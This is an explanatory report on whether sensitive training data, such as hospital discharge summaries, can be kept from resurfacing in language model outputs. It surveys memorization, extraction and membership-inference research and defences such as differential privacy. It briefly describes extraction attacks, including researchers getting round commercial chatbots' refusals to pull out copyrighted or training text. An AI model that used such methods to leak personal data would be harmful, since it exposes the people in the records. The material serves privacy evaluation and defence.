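# Can sensitive training data be reliably kept from surfacing in model outputs?

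## How a trained model can disclose its training data

A language model is a program that continues text, trained on a large body of writing. Parts of that writing can reappear in its output, sometimes word for word. Memorization means that a model has retained specific training text or facts in its parameters, as opposed to general patterns such as grammar or the usual course of pneumonia. Extraction means getting the model to output what it has memorized. When the training text consists of medical records or private messages, both put confidentiality at risk, and whoever trains or releases the model has to judge what it could reveal and to whom.

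### How training leaves text in the weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. It writes by picking one according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned during training. Even a small modern model has billions of them.

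During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly so that those tokens become more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it is

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The loss is zero when the model predicts every token with certainty. Increases in the probability of each token compound quickly over a sequence. A model that gives each of 50 successive tokens a probability of 0.5 will produce that exact sequence less than once in a quadrillion attempts. If the probability is 0.99 per token, it will do so about six times in ten.

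Training usually has at least two stages. In pretraining, a developer runs this procedure on an enormous, mostly public collection of text to produce a general-purpose model. In fine-tuning, the same developer or someone else continues training the model on a smaller collection chosen for a particular use. When that collection is raw text, such as clinical notes, researchers often call this continued pretraining, which is fine-tuning in the broad sense and uses the same procedure.

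Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, or prediction error, on general knowledge and private details alike. Learning to expect "pain" after "the patient was admitted with chest" lowers the loss on thousands of records, but learning the daughter's name after "discharged to the care of her daughter" lowers it on only one. Since no general pattern predicts the name, the weights have to store it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also notes that a model can reduce its loss on rare examples by memorizing them.

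Theoretical work also suggests that some memorization is useful. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites a result by Feldman that a learning system must memorize some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases. It also cites work by Brown and colleagues, who constructed a next-symbol prediction task that requires memorization. Memorization helps because many sub-types in real data occur only once or twice. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. These results concern particular learning problems and do not prove that a clinical model needs to memorize personal details such as a daughter's name. They do make it unlikely that better training alone will eliminate memorization.

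Language models seem to memorize rare passages and repeated passages in different ways. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Hedderich, 2026) traced both in Pythia, a family of open research models. In both cases, the weight changes associated with a memorized passage point in a common direction. For repeated passages, however, other training text counteracts these changes and causes forgetting, which explains why the model needs so many repetitions to memorize them.

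Xiong and colleagues report that text from early in training tends to fade, probably because later updates overwrite it. King and Saade (2026) point out in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that this makes sensitive data less likely to fade, because organisations tend to use their proprietary and sensitive data in fine-tuning, which comes last.

Nobody can search a model's weights for a name, but the model's legal status in Europe depends on whether people can extract personal data from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, states in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to output it. If people can obtain that data by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model is not anonymous, and data protection law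 applies to it.

### The hospital and its records

A hypothetical hospital holds 100,000 discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient goes home. They describe 60,000 patients, some of whom have been admitted a dozen times. The hospital wants to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on these summaries and share the result. The hospital is the data custodian, the body that holds sensitive data and decides who may use it and how.

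Each summary contains direct identifiers, which identify a person on their own, such as a name, phone number or patient number. It also contains quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination, such as a birth date, a postcode or the date of an operation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) illustrate this with a street on which many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. (The guidelines are still a draft. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).) De-identification means removing or altering identifiers, which does not by itself guarantee that nobody can be identified. Re-identification means linking a de-identified record back to the person it describes.

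The closest real counterpart to the hospital's plan is an experiment by Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. That is about 14 notes per patient, against fewer than two at the hospital. The difference matters because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so the same sentences about a patient with many visits may appear in the data many times. The hospital's average patient is less exposed in this respect than the patients in the experiment, but those with a dozen admissions are about as exposed. Ronaghi and colleagues also left the names in and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to study something near the worst case.

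### Four kinds of disclosure

A model can expose the people in a set of records in four ways:

- Reproducing text: a user types the opening line of a discharge summary, and the model completes it as the doctor wrote it.
- Revealing that a person was in the data: an insurer tests a customer's record against a model trained only on HIV patients and concludes that the customer is one of them.
- Stating a fact about a person in other words: asked for a note about a named woman, the model writes a new one that lists her HIV medication.
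- Helping to identify someone in a de-identified record: a model with web search reads a summary without a name and finds the local news report about the same accident.

Reproduction is the easiest of these to measure, since a program can compare outputs with the training text, but its seriousness varies a good deal. When Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model with details of a patient's last appointment, more than a third of the copied text they found was template wording, such as the standard list of symptoms a patient does not have. A count of matching words therefore overstates the harm from such text, and it also misses any diagnosis that the model reveals in different words.

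Membership inference means determining from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so an attacker who already has a record can compute the model's loss on it and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. NIST describes this as one of the most efficient and widely used attacks, and notes that membership alone can be revealing, as in a study of patients with a rare disease. For a model trained on records from the whole hospital, membership shows only that someone was once an inpatient, but it would be far more damaging if the hospital trained a separate model on its psychiatric ward, because membership would then reveal a psychiatric admission.

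Disclosure that paraphrases the training data is harder to identify, because a good medical model is supposed to draw conclusions about patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between inference and disclosure with an example. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that person's record, including the diagnosis, was in the training data.

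Ronaghi and colleagues found a way to distinguish leakage of training data from inference based on general patterns. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they assembled 400 patients, half of whom were in the training data, with equal numbers of patients with and without the diagnosis. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes, and counted as leakage only how much better the model guessed diagnoses for patients it was trained on than for those it wasn't. They found no leakage when the prompt gave only age, sex, occupation and family circumstances, but did find it when the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic.

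Unlike the other three, re-identification doesn't require the model to have memorized anything. The clues are in the record, and the model makes them easy to follow up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model with web search 125 interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after partly redacting them. They estimate that it correctly identified at least nine participants, although they had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of every one. The hospital faces this risk if it shares de-identified summaries or if its model reproduces a summary with the name removed.

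Data can also leak without passing through a trained model's weights. A thief may copy the training files from a hospital's insecure server, even if the model is perfectly protected. A doctor may paste a summary into a commercial chatbot whose operator keeps the conversation. King and Saade report that six major American developers train on customers' chats by default, so a stored prompt may later become training data.

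### Three forms of release

The risk of disclosure depends on what people can do with the model. Publishing the weights gives them the most access. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, submit unlimited prompts, see the exact probability of each token and train the model further. NIST notes that an attacker with this much control can fine-tune away a model's refusals, and Xiong and colleagues describe an attack that uses fine-tuning to recover memorized pretraining text. Publication is also irreversible in practice, because the hospital cannot recall downloaded copies, and attacks invented years later could be used on them.

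When users access a model through a provider's interface, they send prompts and the provider keeps the weights. The provider decides whether users see probabilities or only text, how many prompts they can send, and which outputs to block. It can also withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Users still choose their prompts, which is all the control that many extraction attempts require.

The most restrictive option is to keep the model inside a secure data environment, where approved users can analyse data but not take it out. Ronaghi and colleagues worked in such an environment, and no clinical text left it. The European Data Protection Board accepted in its 2024 opinion that a regulator may judge public and internal models differently, because an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods to extract data from a public model.

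An attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as access. Billing staff, household members and anyone who sees a reminder email can see the kind of appointment details that helped extract so much in the family-practice experiment. The EDPB's draft guidelines list partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who might identify someone, and note that they often have limited access to the data but know things that others do not. Publishing the weights removes that limit, because a neighbour who knows the date of an operation can then download the model and query it.

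### What "reliably" can mean

A custodian who says that a model's training data is reliably protected from disclosure may mean that nobody has ever observed a leak. This is the weakest sense of "reliably", because it depends entirely on who looked and how hard, and even a model that nobody has attacked satisfies it.

The claim may instead be that leaks are rare in testing, which is more informative if the tester states the attack used and the number of attempts. Suppose the hospital picks 3,000 patients at random, prompts the model once about each and finds no disclosure. By the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 60 of its 60,000 patients, and the result applies only to the kind of prompt it tried. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) uses a similar standard, under which the likelihood of obtaining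 someone's data, by extraction or ordinary queries, need not be zero but should be "insignificant" for every person in the data. A low average rate does not meet that standard if most of the leaks involve the patients with a dozen admissions.

The strongest kind of reliability is a mathematical bound on disclosure that holds whatever the attacker tries. Differential privacy (DP) provides one by limiting how much adding or removing one unit of data can change what a procedure outputs. NIST points out that this definition itself limits the success of membership inference. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, give the strength of the guarantee. Smaller values are stronger, and a custodian can truthfully advertise a bound that is too loose to be reassuring. The guarantee also depends on the privacy unit, the amount of data counted as one contribution: a passage, a document, or everything from one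 person. If the hospital counts each discharge summary separately, a patient with twelve summaries gets a much weaker guarantee than the published epsilon and delta.

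## How much text language models reproduce, and why

The usual way to measure memorization is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and see whether it produces the rest. The standard passage is 100 tokens long. The tester supplies the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and compares the output with the other 50 (the suffix), about 38 English words. If every token matches, the passage counts as extracted. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), developers also use this test in their release reports, so a custodian reading about an open-weight model may well find such a figure.

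Measured rates of reproduction are usually low. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open research model with 32 billion weights, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced 0.61% of them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

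### What a single attempt misses

The standard test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token and therefore gives the same output every time. In ordinary use, software usually picks at random among the more likely tokens, so a passage that is absent from the greedy output can still appear regularly.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta, with 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy output differed slightly from the book, so the standard test counted this as a failed extraction. Yet the exact text had a probability of 0.143, so the model produces it about once in seven tries.

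Probabilistic extraction reports this probability instead of a pass or a fail. It is the product of the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens, each given everything before it:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can compute p, the probability that a single attempt produces the suffix, in one pass and without generating any text. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for the number of attempts an attacker needs. By that formula, a 95% chance of success takes about 20 attempts for the *Gatsby* passage and about 3,000 for a passage with a probability of 0.001, the lowest that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count as extraction.

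Exact matching also misses passages that come out with a different dash or spelling. Near-verbatim extraction allows a few changes, typically up to five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. The *Gatsby* passage has many such variants, and together with the exact text they have a probability of at least 0.716. For OLMo 2 32B, the two refinements together raise the share of extractable Wikipedia passages more than fourfold:

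| How the tester counts | Exact match | Up to five tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The near-verbatim figure in the bottom row is a minimum, because the search for variants can miss some. A discharge summary reproduced with a misplaced comma still exposes the patient. Testers who allow near matches should still check identifiers such as phone numbers exactly, because one wrong digit makes it a different number.

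### Matches that prove nothing

A tester can also overcount memorized text, because some text is so predictable that a good model completes it correctly without having seen it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare passages from the training data with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended.

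With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.84% of passages outside it. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore what the model could achieve on new text. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

A match of 50 tokens is therefore strong evidence of memorization. Most of what a hospital wants to protect, such as a diagnosis, is much shorter, so the hospital's tests need a comparison with patients outside the training data, as in the family-practice experiment.

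### Early results

Carlini and others (2021) extracted personal details and other text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, reports 604 confirmed passages from more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. The researchers used a ranking to choose which outputs to check, so the true number may have been higher.

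Carlini and others (2022) found that extraction is more likely when the model is larger, when the passage is repeated more often in the training data, and when the prompt uses a longer stretch of the original text. Nasr and others (2023) showed that a commercial chatbot was also vulnerable. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Nasr's team bypassed the safeguards of an earlier version of ChatGPT and extracted exact training text, the longest piece being just over 4,000 characters.

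### Repetition, size and timing

*FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the best-corroborated finding in this research. This effect is hard to measure in ordinary training data because text that appears often also tends to be simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by randomizing how often each passage appeared. They trained pairs of models on the same web text and added passages, including book extracts, chats and invented biographies, to the data of one model in each pair. Each passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

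Models memorized more when they saw the passages more times, and larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorize them. After the same number of repetitions, the model trained on 500 billion tokens had memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion. In further runs, Wei and colleagues varied when the models saw the extra passages. A model that saw them only in the first quarter of training no longer retained them at the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout.

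One recommendation is to dilute sensitive text in a larger collection and place it early in training. Fine-tuning on hospital records instead concentrates the sensitive text and places it late in training.

The Hubble models also show that detecting memorization depends on the measure used. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-weight model's loss was detectably lower after 4 repetitions, but exact reproduction became detectable only after 16. On three sets of test questions, accuracy rose after the question had appeared in training once. A single exposure can therefore have an effect that the prefix and suffix test does not detect.

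### What the attacker already knows

Each of the main Hubble biographies lists nine details about an invented person, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, someone who knew most of it could use the 8-billion-parameter model to recover a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy, but someone who knew only the name did much worse.

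Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker with only a name could extract more details from the larger of these models than from the model trained on exact copies. This is a concern for the hospital, where successive doctors describe the same patient's history in their own words.

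*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a prompt must follow the original text for a model to reproduce personal information. The researchers collected web passages containing an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle, and gave models the 200 tokens before it. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses correctly, or 15%. When the researchers reworded the prompts in English, the models produced a quarter to a third as many correct email addresses and handles.

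In models with multilingual training, translating prompts faithfully reduced extraction less than rewording them did. With prompts in French, Italian, Spanish or German, Qwen 2.5 7B produced 59% to 69% as many correct email addresses as it did in English, while GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, produced about 16% as many. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the original text was structured. This is easy to learn for hospital documents, because anyone who has received one discharge summary knows the layout of the others.

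### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can memorize in total. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model could improve its predictions only by memorizing. As they used larger datasets, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

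At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate that one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, some 2,000 times that capacity, so the model can have memorized only a small part of the text. In their experiments on real text, once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns.

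The hospital cannot rely on this limit to protect its records. If its summaries average 1,000 words, the whole collection comes to about 0.6 gigabytes, well within the estimated capacity. The comparison is rough, because pretraining has already used some of that capacity and the estimate comes from models with at most 20 million weights, but it gives no reason to think the records would not fit.

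Morris and colleagues also found that as a training set without duplicates grows, a model eventually completes seen and unseen passages at the same rate. They conclude that any remaining extraction reflects the model's general ability. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that "unseen" text often contains near-copies of training text, and that the failure of one extraction method does not show that others would fail.

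Removing every exact copy of a text from the training data does not always stop a model from reproducing it. In an experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a small OLMo model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the data and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them. Many of the memorized texts they found were software licences, which circulate in many slightly different versions, so near-copies may well have remained in the data. When deleting a sensitive record, it is worth also looking for altered copies.

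Extraction and membership inference can also give very different results for the same model. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference worked almost perfectly (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing), although the extraction rate was zero. Even if the hospital's model reproduces none of its training text, an outsider may still be able to work out who was a patient.

### Whole books

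Cooper and others (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had thoroughly memorized some books. Given a short opening prompt, the model reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later examined four books from the same model's training data, passage by passage. For each, they used as a baseline a book by the same author published after the model's training ended. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

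Attackers cannot always extract the text a model has memorized. By sampling outputs at random, with 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The least probable of the book's memorized passages would take around 3 × 10²¹ attempts. However, anyone who has the model's weights can search directly for the most probable outputs instead.

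Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers found ways round the refusals. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
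|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank their safety. The *Harry Potter* results are also not typical. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the target book, even though the researchers mainly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. They recovered nothing from one novel, *The Duchess War*, with any of the four models. GPT-4.1 produced no qualifying passage from *A Game of Thrones*, only new prose with the same characters and events. A similar imitation of a medical record would still be a disclosure if it kept the patient and the diagnosis.

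### Real addresses and invented ones

The best public evidence on personal details comes from the staff emails of Enron, an American energy company. These emails are a standard research collection, and the Pile, a public collection of training text, includes a version of them. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted GPT-J, a model trained on the Pile, 5,000 times with a blank email header. Over three such runs, the outputs contained an average of 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron data. Prompts that began with text from Enron emails produced only slightly more, 413.

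The researchers compared every address with a list of 86,689 that they had found in both the original emails and the Pile. This check is essential because language models readily generate fake addresses that look real. GPT-J's outputs contained nearly 5,000 distinct email-like strings, of which only 7.5% were on the list. With a different set of prompts, the smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B produced 1,632 such strings, of which 27 were on the list. Zeng and others had earlier reported 245 addresses from that model using the same number of prompts, but they had not separated real addresses from fake ones.

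An unchecked count can exaggerate a leak many times over or lead a developer to dismiss a real leak as made-up text. The list covered only Enron, so some of the other strings may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile. Only someone with access to the original records can make this comparison for the hospital's model, so the hospital must do it or arrange for it.

A match with the list does not prove memorization either, because many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, and a model that has learned the pattern can guess some of them. Makhlouf and colleagues still count correct guesses as leaks, since the output exposes a real person's contact details.

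Repetition had a strong effect here too. The table combines all 63 runs, with seven models and three kinds of prompt:

| Times the address appears in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

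For phone numbers, the share rose from 1.4% of those that appeared once to 26.3% of those that appeared 46 times or more.

### From famous books to a record that appears once

Famous books are a poor guide to how much models reproduce private records, because a well-known novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies, extracts and quotations. Fame by itself seems to matter little. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, the smaller models memorized both about equally well, and the larger models memorized the popular books only slightly better. *Killer Instinct* shows that a model can train on a whole published novel and retain almost none of it.

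A private record that appears once in the training data is therefore much less likely to be reproduced than *Harry Potter*, but it can still surface. Hedderich found that the Pythia models memorized some rare passages without repetition, and Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared only once.

That rate of about 1 in 600 does not apply to the hospital's model, which would be trained on far less text. The Pile contains hundreds of billions of tokens, while 100,000 summaries of 1,000 words each come to about 130 million. Wei and colleagues found that the same text leaves a stronger trace in a model when the training collection is smaller. Developers also often train on a small collection several times during fine-tuning.

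Suppose the hospital makes three passes over the summaries, each of which has the patient's phone number at the top. The number then appears in training 3 times for a patient with one admission and 36 times for a patient with twelve. In the Enron data, the recovery rate began to climb steeply at around 14 repetitions, but the climb could start sooner in a smaller collection. Finding out how often fine-tuned models disclose such details requires direct measurement, as in the family-practice experiment.

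### Is memorization of personal data atypical?

ICLE argues in its brief that verbatim reproduction is rare relative to the size of modern training collections and mainly affects repeated or highly predictable text. It considers people with a large online presence, such as academics and journalists, most at risk. A model is unlikely to reproduce a detail about a private individual unless many web pages repeat it, and removing duplicates from the training data reduces the risk further.

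Much of the evidence supports this account. In the Enron test, the 20% of addresses that appeared most often made up 83% of those recovered. The evidence gives less support to ICLE's further claim that extraction depends on contrived prompts containing pieces of the original text. The blank header, which contained no text from any real email, worked almost as well as prompts that included such text.

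The main objection to ICLE's argument is that a low disclosure rate can still affect many people. If the hospital's model disclosed the details of 1 patient in 600, it would expose 100 of the hospital's 60,000 patients. At the 1.4% rate for phone numbers that appeared once, it would expose about 850. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why the European Data Protection Board asks about the likelihood for each person rather than the average. ICLE acknowledges that tests on ordinary text do not settle whether someone can get a model to output sensitive personal information.

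ICLE's brief defends the developers of general-purpose models, who train on text from the web and mostly fall outside HIPAA, America's health privacy law. HIPAA does cover healthcare providers, and ICLE accepts that they run a legal risk when they use a model in a way that discloses identifiable information. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records cannot rely on the argument that such disclosures are unusual.

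## Models fine-tuned on confidential records

Fine-tuning on hospital records favors memorization more than pretraining on web text does, because the collection is smaller, the model passes over it more often, and the documents closely resemble each other. Fine-tuned models leak personal details more readily than pretrained ones, according to *PII-Scope* (2025), a comparison of extraction attacks.

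### Why fine-tuning favours memorization

Pretraining usually passes over most of its text once or a few times, but developers may fine-tune on a small collection for ten passes or more. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models memorized from student essays with real personal details, invented job applications and published medical cases. Memorization increased with more passes, fewer training records and a higher learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights.

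They attribute this to the order in which a model learns. It first learns patterns that many records share and then, if training continues, the details of individual records. Developers can therefore limit memorization by setting some records aside and stopping training when the model's loss on them (the validation loss) no longer falls. Early stopping prevented much of the memorization in these experiments, but not all of it. Personal details in the essays were hard to protect this way, because the model was already memorizing them while its predictions of the ordinary text around them were still improving.

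Training on a large collection can make a model memorize a few unusual records more strongly. In one experiment, 1% of 2,000 job applications came with a question that the model could answer only by memorizing a random four-digit number. The model memorized these 20 numbers far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 applications alone. The other 99% kept the validation loss falling for several more passes, each of which gave the model another chance to memorize the numbers. Rare diagnoses in a hospital's records are at similar risk.

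The fixed layout of discharge summaries also gives attackers ready-made prompts, and experiments by Nazare and colleagues showed how much exact wording helps. But a heading that appears in every summary doesn't identify a patient, so an attacker looking for a particular person also needs a detail such as an admission date.

A patient's name may also appear several times in one summary and again in the next, and a senior doctor's name may appear in thousands of summaries. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing* (2025) reports that adding new personal details to the training data can make other details easier to extract, and that reducing the risk for one person can increase it for another. If the hospital retrains the model after a patient withdraws, it should therefore repeat its tests for everyone else.

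### An early attempt on clinical notes

In 2021, Lehman and others trained BERT, an early language model, on clinical notes and tried to recover patient data from it. Their simple methods largely failed. BERT fills in missing words instead of writing continuous text, and it has at most a few hundred million weights.

The result provides little evidence about the models hospitals would fine-tune today, which have billions of weights and can write a whole note. Attacks have also become more specific. Ronaghi and colleagues, for example, used appointment details in the family-practice experiment.

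### Discharge summaries from Munich

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on records much like the hypothetical hospital's, 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university orthopaedics department, dated 1996 to 2014. They also used 2,553 pathology reports from the same hospital and about 30,000 invented financial documents in seven languages.

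Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1 billion weights. For the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues also tested six other models with up to 12 billion weights. They trained the models to write the follow-up plan from a summary. Names appeared only in the input, because the researchers had masked any names in the plans. The hospital's proposal is riskier in this respect, since training on raw summaries rewards the model for predicting every name.

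To test a model, the researchers gave it the 50 tokens before a name and let it write up to 25 more. In a stronger version of the attack, they also gave it the name's first letter. A generated name counted as a match if it was at least 90% similar to the original, which allowed for small misspellings. Depending on the measure, it had to match the name that belonged at that point or, more loosely, any name in the collection. Some of the names belong to doctors, so a match doesn't necessarily identify a patient.

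They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with four protective methods:

- Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record and adds noise to the weight adjustments.
- Unlearning continues training after fine-tuning to make selected names less probable.
- Regularization applies a similar penalty during fine-tuning.
- Preference training gives the fine-tuned model pairs of passages, one with the personal details masked, and trains it to favour the masked version.

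The table shows how often Llama models produced the correct name for the discharge summaries when the prompt included the name's first letter. The figures for the smaller fine-tuned models are averages over three to five training runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Training | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 25 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 | 48 |
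| Differential privacy | 27 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 29 | 51 |
| Preference training | 31 | 3 |

Without the first letter, the smaller models produced almost no correct names, except in the single run with regularization. In that run, the model gave the correct name 2,006 times, but these were only 17 different names repeated.

Preference training looks best for the larger model, but the result may depend on the prompt. Szep and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to recover text from its training data, but only on the 1-billion-weight model, so their results don't show whether the larger model would still reveal so little.

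Those prompts also showed a weakness in the looser way of counting. With them, the ordinary fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names, up from 1,334. Szep and colleagues conclude that simpler attacks underestimate memorization. But the original model, which had never seen the summaries, produced 17,282 names with the same prompt, so most of the increase can't be due to fine-tuning.

### Why the differentially private models still produced names

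The differentially private models trained on the discharge summaries had an epsilon of 2 or 6 and a delta of 0.00001. The comparison across model sizes used an epsilon of 6. The privacy unit was a single training record, which was one discharge summary.

Before fine-tuning, the model with 8 billion weights produced 13 correct names from prompts without the first letter. It also produced 13 after fine-tuning with differential privacy, compared with 8 after ordinary fine-tuning. The higher count doesn't necessarily mean that differential privacy failed, because it limits only what the model learns from the new records, and a large model can also guess common names or use clues in the prompt.

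The 3-billion-weight models gave similar results. When any name from the collection counted as a match, the protected model produced 1,043 matches, close to the original model's 945 and far below the 4,803 after ordinary fine-tuning. A count of names is therefore hard to interpret without the same test on the original model. The protected models may still have memorized some names, since the names they produced may differ from those the original models produced.

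The privacy unit is a second reason for caution. Szep and colleagues point out that this kind of differential privacy protects whoever contributed a record, but not everyone the record mentions. The Munich data did not show which summaries belonged to the same patient, so the researchers could not test protection for whole patients.

### How many copies make a secret extractable

The Munich study found only a weak relationship between how often a name appeared and how often the model produced it, with frequency explaining less than a quarter of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most common, yet the model memorized them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. A later experiment found a much stronger effect when training directly rewarded the model for producing the secret.

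Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 canaries, which are secrets put into training data to see whether they later surface. Each was an email address or phone number that appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times among 75,000 other training examples. The researchers made three passes over the data and then gave each model the text before the secret. The table shows the share of canaries that came out, averaged over three runs:

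| Copies in the data | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Extracting at least half the canaries took 10 copies for Llama and Gemma 2 and 50 for Gemma 3. VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, never reached half. The first successful extraction came at 1 or 2 copies for Gemma 2 and at 10 or 20 for Gemma 3, depending on the run. To check whether some canaries were simply easier to extract, Noor and colleagues repeated the Gemma 2 experiment with the same 50 canaries at five levels of repetition. They extracted none at 1 copy and 90% at 10.

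This table is a poor basis for choosing a model. In a second set of runs, the researchers chose different training settings for each model to get good performance on its tasks. In those runs, Gemma 3 revealed 30% of the canaries that appeared once, with large differences between runs, and 94% of those that appeared ten times. VaultGemma's rate at ten copies rose from 0% to 96%. A threshold measured under one set of training settings therefore gives little assurance under another.

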